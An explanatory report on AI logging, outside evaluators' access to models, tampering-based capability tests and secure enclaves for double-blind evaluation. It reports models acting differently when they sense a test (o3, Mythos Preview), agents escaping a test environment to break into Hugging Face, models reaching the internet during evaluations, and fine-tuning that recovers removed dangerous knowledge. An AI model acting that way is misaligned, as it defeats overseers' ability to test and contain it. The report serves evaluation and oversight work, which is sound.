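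The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period. Organisations may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and security counts as a purpose, so a firm has to justify its own figure. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum for systems it classes as high-risk, whose providers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months.

Courts can override a deletion date. According to the website Proqtor, a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted. The order didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

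Deletion dates also have to cover backups, test records and old models. Deleting a conversation does not remove it from a model already trained on it, and the firm keeps earlier models in case it discovers poisoned data. It should set a deletion date for each earlier model and let only the release account read it until then. For logs, keeping the text for 30 days and reviewing it automatically would be a sensible start, since most refund disputes and attacks should come to light within that time.

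### Recording who looked

An *access log* records each time someone opens, copies, changes or deletes protected data. Under NIST's general catalogue, each entry should include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. For personal data, the firm should add which records the person opened, why, who approved it and whether they exported anything. A useful entry might record that at 14:10 on 4 March, reviewer 7 opened conversation 88213 on laptop 31 because of filter alert 552, and exported nothing.

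The log should include refused attempts, because ten refusals in a row may be the first sign of a stolen login. It should leave out conversation text, or it becomes another copy to protect. After a breach, the log also helps the firm work out whose data was exposed. The firm needs to know this quickly because the GDPR usually gives it 72 hours to notify the regulator.

The people whose actions the log records must not be able to edit it. Otherwise an employee who looks up a former partner's conversations can delete the entry, and honest colleagues can't prove that they didn't do the same. This matters most for administrators, who can reach the most data. The system that displays conversations should write the log entry before it shows anything and immediately send the entry to a separate machine, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

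If each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, tampering can be detected because changing an old entry means the hashes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole machine could recalculate all the hashes, so the firm should send the latest hash each day to a person outside the team, such as its auditor. If earlier entries were later rewritten, the recalculated hash would not match that person's copy.

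A log does little to protect personal data if nobody reads it. Software can check it daily for unusual behaviour, such as a reviewer opening 200 conversations when the usual number is 15. A person from outside the group should also compare a random sample of entries with the reasons given, because software can't distinguish an invented reason from a real one.

The log also shows which permissions people no longer use. NIST lets each organisation choose how often to review them, while the Cloud Security Alliance requires yearly reviews. If people stop needing access at random times, an unneeded permission lasts six months on average under yearly reviews, about six weeks under quarterly ones and two weeks under monthly ones. Monthly reviews are reasonable for the few people who can read raw conversations, and quarterly reviews for everyone else. If twelve people can read raw conversations and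 only five have done so since the last review, the other seven should lose the permission and request it again when they need it.

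## Choosing how much access an outside evaluation needs

An organisation that invites an outside evaluator has to decide what the evaluator may see and do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how auditors seek more access to the model and companies resist. The two sides can agree more easily if they start from the question the evaluation has to answer, because some questions require far less access than others.

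| Question | Access to the model | Information and people |
|---|---|---|
| What does the public product say? | Ordinary queries, with a high cap and a fixed version | System prompt, notice of any change |
| What could the model do with its safeguards removed? | A version that doesn't refuse, filters switched off, fine-tuning | Dangerous subjects in the training data, the company's own test results |
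| Does the model hide its aims? | Full written reasoning, internal activity, permission to alter both | Training data and methods |
| Does the company follow its own security rules? | Little or none | Approval records, logs, incident reports, staff interviews |

### What a public product says

An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot gives bad refund advice or treats some customers worse than others can simply ask it questions. This is black-box access, which Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the minimum for an informative audit. They add that it carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. Someone who studied only the weights would miss the effect of the system prompt and the filters.

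Goyal and colleagues tested how much audits benefit from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to audit other models. They varied the probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make. In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small models whose true gaps they could measure.

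Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

The customer-service firm is in the same position. Suppose its assistant wrongly rejects 5% of refund requests in fluent English and 7% of those with a learner's mistakes. An evaluator needs about 2,200 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Sending all 4,400 would take 88 days at the cap of 50 messages a day, so a higher cap is the most useful thing the firm can give this evaluator.

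The evaluator also needs to know what they are testing. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers, eight of whom complained about missing information. It describes an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. The evaluator could make a similar mistake if the firm changes its prompt halfway through the 4,400 requests.

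### What a model could do with its safeguards removed

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator learns little about whether the model could have helped. To measure that ability, the evaluator needs a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the input and output filters switched off. The result matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning, but theft of the weights or a new jailbreak could also expose the ability.

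Even a version of a model that answers every question may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of a small Llama model after training meant to remove biological knowledge that people could misuse. They tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that used only prompts and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

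The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice test questions correctly. The most successful removal method brought this down to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompts raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering method raised it to 66%.

Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompts on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a method it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that method on 60 versions. The tampering results also modestly improved predictions of how well the best prompts would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

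Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since the secret method beat it on five versions. All the versions came from one small model, and other models may behave differently. The estimate can also be too cautious. If a company keeps its weights secure and doesn't sell fine-tuning, the 28% is closer to its present risk and the 66% shows the risk if the weights were stolen, so an evaluator should report both.

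### Whether a model hides its aims

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, calls this *evaluation awareness* in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The paper describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. This experiment requires access to edit the model's reasoning, which a normal API doesn't give.

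Models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request, and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time. The model wrote down its awareness 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness, as well as to unedited reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have any tool the company has for suppressing a model's awareness of tests.

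Apollo would benefit from this access, since testing models is its business, but its central argument is sound. An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can't rule out that the model is behaving differently because it is being tested. The evidence is less complete. The o3 result supports editing a model's reasoning more directly than it supports reading activations, and nobody knows how often Mythos Preview was really aware of a test, so the 6.5% can't be checked against a true rate. Apollo also says evaluators should assume that awareness affects every black-box result, which seems too strong for a test of refund advice, where the model has no obvious reason to behave differently.

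Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals helps in detecting lies. They tested probes on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 conversations but no view of the internals, the probes averaged 0.90. With only 100 conversations and the activations of one layer, they averaged 0.92, so access to a single layer made up for having far less data. With 3,000 conversations and one layer's activations, they reached 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

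The probes were trained on labelled examples of one type of lie. On other types, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and access. More access made them worse on one type, perhaps because they had fitted details specific to the training examples. Someone looking for a hidden aim has no labelled examples of it, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. Activations are useful, but they don't yet provide a dependable lie detector.

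Access to training data may also help. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team limited to an API did not. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one exercise with one planted objective.

### Whether a company follows its own security rules

To learn how someone got around xAI's prompt review in May 2025, an evaluator would have needed approval records, server logs and interviews with the staff involved. Even complete access to Grok's weights would not have shown this. Evaluators need such records and interviews whenever they check a company's conduct.

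*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists release checklists, decision records, incident reports and interviews with staff in several departments among the evidence auditors need. Suppose a company says that nobody can release a model without a second person's approval. An evaluator could pick 30 releases at random, compare each approval with what ran on the servers, and ask engineers what they do when the approver is on holiday. The evaluator has to choose the sample, because the company could leave out problematic releases.

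Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can be correct for the system it examined but not for the company as a whole. The flagship product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not, and a company may build its public API carefully but protect the model's weights poorly.

Outside investigators' access can be tightly limited. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. This access may have been enough for the seven questions, but it left little room to investigate anything unexpected.

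### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving evaluators access to more than a model's outputs. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of, and they are likely to miss rare failures such as backdoors. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The evaluator also can't test the model and its filters separately, so they may not know which stopped a harmful answer.

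White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because it gives the evaluator *gradients*, which show how a small change in one of the model's numbers would change its output. Software can use gradients to guide its search for an input that causes a failure, rather than guessing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well for text than for images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and that some black-box methods are competitive on language models. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box searches on open models, which an evaluator can run without help from the company being tested.

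Access to a model's internals might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that it doesn't pander than any number of sample conversations. The principle is right, but evaluators will seldom be able to use it this way. A capable model's internal activity will probably reflect a user's stated politics even if the model never panders to them, and a poor classifier may miss this information even when it is present.

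The first of two opposing arguments is that outputs answer some questions well. Casper and colleagues criticise Google for telling the EU in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The claim was wrong as a general rule, but the fairness results suggest that it holds for some audits. Bucknall and Trager also found that basic queries were enough for many evaluations. Five of the 15 evaluation papers they reviewed relied on an API alone, compared with none of the 25 papers about how models work internally. The researchers they interviewed doubted that basic queries would remain enough for future models.

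Deeper access can expose trade secrets and details that help attackers, and preparing it takes staff who may already be busy with a release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think companies can likely manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact for the evaluator. They argue mostly by analogy and don't estimate how many hours these measures would take, so a small developer has reason to be less confident.

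The case for black-box access also depends on the company returning the model's real answers. In another of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, a dishonest developer sometimes reported a small model's response to a different input. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, however many queries they made. Each further level of access raised the average score, apart from one middle layer, but the average reached only about 0.7. An evaluator can make a simpler check by repeating some of the questions from an ordinary customer account that the company doesn't know about.

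Casper and colleagues are therefore right about hidden aims, removable safeguards and companies that might cheat. For evaluating an honest company's public product, extra queries will often help more than access to the model's internals.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluations of dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Each level includes everything in the one before.

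| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, a helpful-only version, snapshots from training, written reasoning, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, full access to the filters |
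| Information | System prompt, dangerous subjects in the training data, summary of internal tests, list of safeguards and how well they work | Settings for tools and data connections, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the datasets, design of the agent software, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

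Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in abilities, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think leading companies could clearly provide AL2, and some have already provided parts of it. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

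AL2 can save time by giving evaluators token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to 1 request in 10,000. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability from a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. This works only for an exact wording, so the evaluator still has to think of the answer.

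The time evaluators have matters as much as the depth of their access. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the AL1 minimum. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators with only a few days can make little use of activations or 500 pages of internal reports. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply.

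In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with token probabilities, a choice of methods for picking tokens, fine-tuning and more information about the model, all of which appear by AL2. They also asked for two things the levels don't list, which are versions that stay available after newer ones replace them and families of related models, such as models of different sizes. An evaluator using the levels as a checklist should add stable versions, because they matter to anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation.

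That list may understate what researchers need, because Bucknall and Trager counted the access that published papers had used. Their count leaves out projects that researchers couldn't do for lack of access. Seven of their 12 interviewees said that the access available to them influenced which projects they pursued.

An agreement should list each permission by name, because labels for access vary. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. The two papers reach similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both. He also co-wrote the tampering study and *Frontier AI Auditing*.

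### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way for them to show that they comply, but they may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission would begin enforcement, including requests for access to models.

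The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm. Companies that sign it must have independent outside evaluators test these models. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may skip the outside evaluation if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

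Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate to the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. Apollo Research points out that adequate access under the code can include activations and gradients for a company's own evaluators.

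The code doesn't define which access is "appropriate" in a particular case. It allows three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation. The lowest standard, best practice, is somewhat circular because it means the methods that model providers accept as the best for assessing and reducing these risks. If providers all give evaluators little access, they can help keep the standard low. The 20 days are more useful to an evaluator because anyone can check them.

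Apollo wants the EU to publish guidelines that define state-of-the-art access. It also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company shows that the outside evaluators don't need it or can do equally good work another way. This rule would be fairly easy to apply, and the access it requires would improve as companies' own methods do, but a company that barely tests its models would have to provide little.

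### How far a reader can rely on the result

To assess access, Brundage and colleagues start with how much confidence a reader can justifiably take from an audit of a leading AI company, which they describe using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, queries to one system, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
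| AAL-2, moderate | Months, grey-box access, internal records, interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
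| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Many of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

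Assurance levels and access levels measure different things. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model for five weeks could still say little about the company, because they would not have examined its other models or release decisions. Checking whether a company follows its own security rules requires at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. The customer-service firm needs nothing on this scale and can hire someone to send the 4,400 refund requests and try to break the rule in each row of its rights table.

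The evaluator should state the agreed level of access next to the finding, as far as the publication terms allow. "We found no dangerous biological knowledge" would have been an honest report on the Llama version that scored 28%, but readers would also have needed to know that the evaluator had used only prompts.

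## Securing the access given to outside evaluators

Once a developer and an outside evaluator have agreed how much access a test needs, they have to keep anyone else from getting that access. Anthropic apparently had trouble with this in April 2026. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview, a model it planned to give only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model that same day and kept using it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

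SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's login details with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. They seem to have guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

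Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. No report says that anyone copied the weights.

A secret web address stops protecting a model as soon as someone guesses it, so the server should check on every request whether the user is allowed to use that model. Under least privilege, a contractor's login should work only for the models that contractor is evaluating, though the reports don't make clear whether the login used in this case was meant to cover Mythos.

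Monitoring might have helped too. To avoid being noticed by Anthropic, the group asked only for simple things such as websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A filter that looks for cyberattacks would miss such requests. But software that compared each account's activity with its stated purpose could have raised an alert when an evaluator's account was being used to build websites instead of running tests.

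The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the security executive David Lindner estimates that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use the model, and that he calls a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The developer should therefore approve a short list of people at each organisation, as well as the organisation itself.

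Anthropic could at least close the accounts, but Meta couldn't do that in 2023, when its LLaMA model appeared on BitTorrent after Meta had given copies to approved researchers. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors, made worse by weak protection. Meta had chosen the recipients but had not restricted access to the files themselves, and an expiry date on access has no effect on a copy someone already has.

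### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Developers can start identifying the risks of eight types of access with a matrix that Hurel and colleagues published for RUSI in May 2026. Among these risks, *model theft* means getting a working copy of the model, including by distillation, and *capability reconstruction* means learning enough about how the developer built a model to build a similar one. *Credential compromise* means an attacker obtains an evaluator's login, and *access persistence* means access still works after the agreed period. The matrix also covers manipulation of the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure and *weaponisation*, the use of the model to do real harm.

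A *high* rating means the access is the main route for an attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. *Medium* means the access helps noticeably but isn't the main route, and *low* means it contributes little or only indirectly.

| Access type | What it covers | Rated high for |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers, token probabilities, written reasoning | Jailbreaks |
| Reading the model's internals | Weights, activations, architecture | Model theft, accidental exposure |
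| Writing to the model's internals | Fine-tuning, editing weights or safety controls | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration | System prompts, settings | None |
| Training data | Data samples, training methods | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Test sets, known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections | Code execution, network access, filters | Access persistence |
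| Computing infrastructure | Servers, hardware, networks | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Write access to a model's internals has the worst ratings, with four high ones, while no other type of access has more than two. This fits the earlier point that an altered model is worse than a jailbreak.

The ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies, and come from the same Google-supported work with 39 experts that produced the list of threats. That work included three online workshops in late 2025. The ratings cover only closed models, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. A high rating means that this access would be the main way to carry out an attack, not that the attack is likely or would do much damage.

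The overall ranking also does not closely match the individual ratings. Hurel and colleagues write that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, yet configuration is the only type without a high rating. The matrix is therefore more useful for spotting risks a developer has forgotten than for deciding which of two requests is safer.

### One grant from request to closure

Suppose Harbour Lab, an invented evaluator, asks a developer for six weeks of fine-tuning access to a closed model, from 11 January to 19 February 2027. It wants to learn how much dangerous biological knowledge the model would reveal if someone removed its safeguards. The request names four researchers, the model version, a maximum of 40 fine-tuning runs and the place where Harbour Lab will store its transcripts.

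Fine-tuning is write access, so the developer reads that row of the matrix. It finds high ratings for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence. Theft, accidental exposure and credential compromise are rated medium, but after the Mythos case a developer would be unwise to neglect the logins. It then chooses controls of three kinds:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
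|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A separate copy of the model, which live servers refuse to load | A second employee approves anything that leaves the test area | Harbour Lab may alter only this copy |
| Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | An agreed private channel for reporting flaws | A duty to use that channel |
| Weaponisation | Only the access this test needs | Checks on the four researchers | A duty to report dangerous abilities within 24 hours |
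| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | A closing checklist | A fixed end date with no automatic extension |
| Credential compromise | A physical security key for each researcher | Alerts for use that doesn't fit the plan | A security assessment first, and prompt notice of any breach |
| Model theft and accidental exposure | No downloads of weights | Review of session records, security training | Rules on storing and destroying data |

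Most of these controls come from a list by Hurel and colleagues, who make the developer responsible for the technical controls and both sides responsible for nearly all the others. They rate manipulation high for this kind of access, but their list has no entry for it, so the controls in the first row are additions.

Giving Harbour Lab its own copy removes most of the manipulation risk, because customers never use that copy. But a copy that has lost its safeguards and answers questions about biological weapons is the version a criminal would most want to steal, so the developer should protect it at least as well as the original.

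The 24-hour reporting deadline is invented, since Hurel and colleagues leave the number of hours to the parties. They also recommend that the contract include a safe harbour for good-faith research. Without one, Harbour Lab's researchers could break the developer's ordinary terms by doing what the developer asked.

Each researcher needs a separate login, as the developer's own staff do, with an expiry date that must also cover *tokens*, which let one program connect to another without a password. If the developer cancels a researcher's password but leaves a token working, a program can still use it to get in. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in 2025, thieves stole tokens from a Salesloft chatbot and used them to take large amounts of customer data from Salesforce.

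We can estimate how much the expiry date reduces risk by again assuming that each account has a 2% chance of being taken over in a year. The chance that at least one of four independent accounts is taken over is about 0.9% over six weeks. If nobody closes the accounts, it rises to about 7.8% over a full year, even though Harbour Lab gets no benefit from them in the other 46 weeks.

The evaluator's test environment also needs checking, because it can give a model more access than anyone intended. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. Before Harbour Lab starts work, the developer should confirm that the environment blocks outside connections.

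The logins and tokens expire automatically on 19 February. The following Monday, an employee tries each one and records that it fails. If Harbour Lab needs another week, it has to make a new request with a new end date.

The developer then deletes the altered copies, their backups and the training examples that Harbour Lab uploaded. Harbour Lab deletes its transcripts except those that support its findings, which it keeps encrypted for an agreed period in case someone challenges the findings. Each side signs a statement that lists the deleted files by hash, with the time and method of deletion.

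The statement is evidence that someone deleted those files, but it can't prove that nobody made another copy. Encrypting each file with its own key from the start helps, because destroying the key makes any forgotten encrypted copy unreadable, but it doesn't protect text that a researcher decrypted and saved elsewhere. Never giving Harbour Lab the weights therefore matters more than getting its promise to delete them.

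### Remote sessions

Harbour Lab can do all this work through a *remote session*. A researcher signs in to a desktop that runs on the developer's servers and sees only its screen. They can write code, start fine-tuning and read the model's answers, but the desktop blocks downloads and internet connections. To take a result away, the researcher puts it in an outgoing folder, and a developer employee checks it for weights and other secrets before releasing it. This arrangement makes it hard to remove a large file, but it doesn't keep every detail secret, because a researcher can still photograph the screen.

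A stricter version gives the researcher no direct access to the real data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one that uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined. The owner gives the researcher invented data in the same format as the real data. The researcher writes code that works on the invented data and sends it to the owner with an explanation. If the owner approves the code, it runs on the real data and the researcher receives only the result.

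The video site Dailymotion tried this in 2023. Outside researchers examined whether its recommendation software disproportionately favoured highly suggestive videos, and found that it didn't. They never saw the underlying viewing data, which spared both sides an extensive legal review. But Dailymotion could have refused the question, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may have to require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

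### Why an evaluator may also need secrecy

A remote session protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, because the developer runs the machine and can record every test question. The session records that help the developer detect theft may contain the whole test.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give several reasons to keep an evaluator's test questions and scoring methods private. Test questions that get into a model's training data, even by accident, lose much of their value. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows how an evaluator calculates the score can also improve the score without improving the model.

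They compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and changed how the engine's emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

They define the problem using sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a *mutual privacy problem* if P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning each side needs information the other wants to keep private. For example, Harbour Lab needs to work with a model whose weights are secret, and the developer needs assurance that Harbour Lab is keeping to the agreed test, which it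 could most easily get by reading Harbour Lab's secret questions.

A developer can promise not to record an evaluator's test questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that the evaluator could verify this. As a precaution, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld another set.

It is unclear how often developers misuse questions that evaluators send them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. This shows that contamination is common, but not that any developer took the questions from a confidential evaluation.

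Secrecy can also weaken the evaluation. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide much of this help by giving more access and information, although the evaluator may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Harbour Lab could compromise by explaining its method and hiding only the questions.

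Bucknall and colleagues suggest three ways to protect both the developer and the evaluator. A trusted intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer gives up some control, and the intermediary becomes another organisation whose logins an attacker can steal. Cryptographic software might one day prove that a developer isn't recording the evaluator's questions, though in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on this. The third option, a secure enclave, has progressed the most since then.

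### How two parties share an enclave

The secure enclaves that protect an owner's weights from a cloud provider can also serve two parties who don't trust each other, as long as both know what the software inside will do with their data. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for an evaluation with PySyft:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare the model and the test.
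2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software. If the hash isn't the one they expect, they send nothing.
4. If necessary, each uploads an imitation of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
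6. Each reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The hash in the third step is useful only if the parties know what software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can build the software from its public source code and get the same hash. Each party can then check for itself or rely on someone it trusts, and one honest person who gets a different hash can reveal that the software was substituted.

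The sixth step is difficult because the code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide passages of its code. A program then confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, the list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The other side learns that the hidden code can't leak the questions or the weights, but not what the code calculates.

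The arrangement still requires some trust. The chip's maker vouches for the chip, and the chip's lowest-level software is closed source, so nobody else can rebuild it. If the maker and the cloud provider worked together, they could defeat the protection.

### What the trials achieved

OpenMined tried a shared enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. In place of secret material, the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to transferring the material, running the model and returning the results.

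Beers and Toner concluded from this work that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. That conclusion was premature, because the trial protected nothing secret and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which many companies want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also acknowledges early funding and support from the Georgetown University centre where Beers and Toner work.

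A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, into an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions belonged to the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

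Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the result for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper supports a weaker claim, because some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and the team judged it too much work to replace. AVERI could not inspect all of that code or check it against the approved list, a limitation it knew about and accepted.

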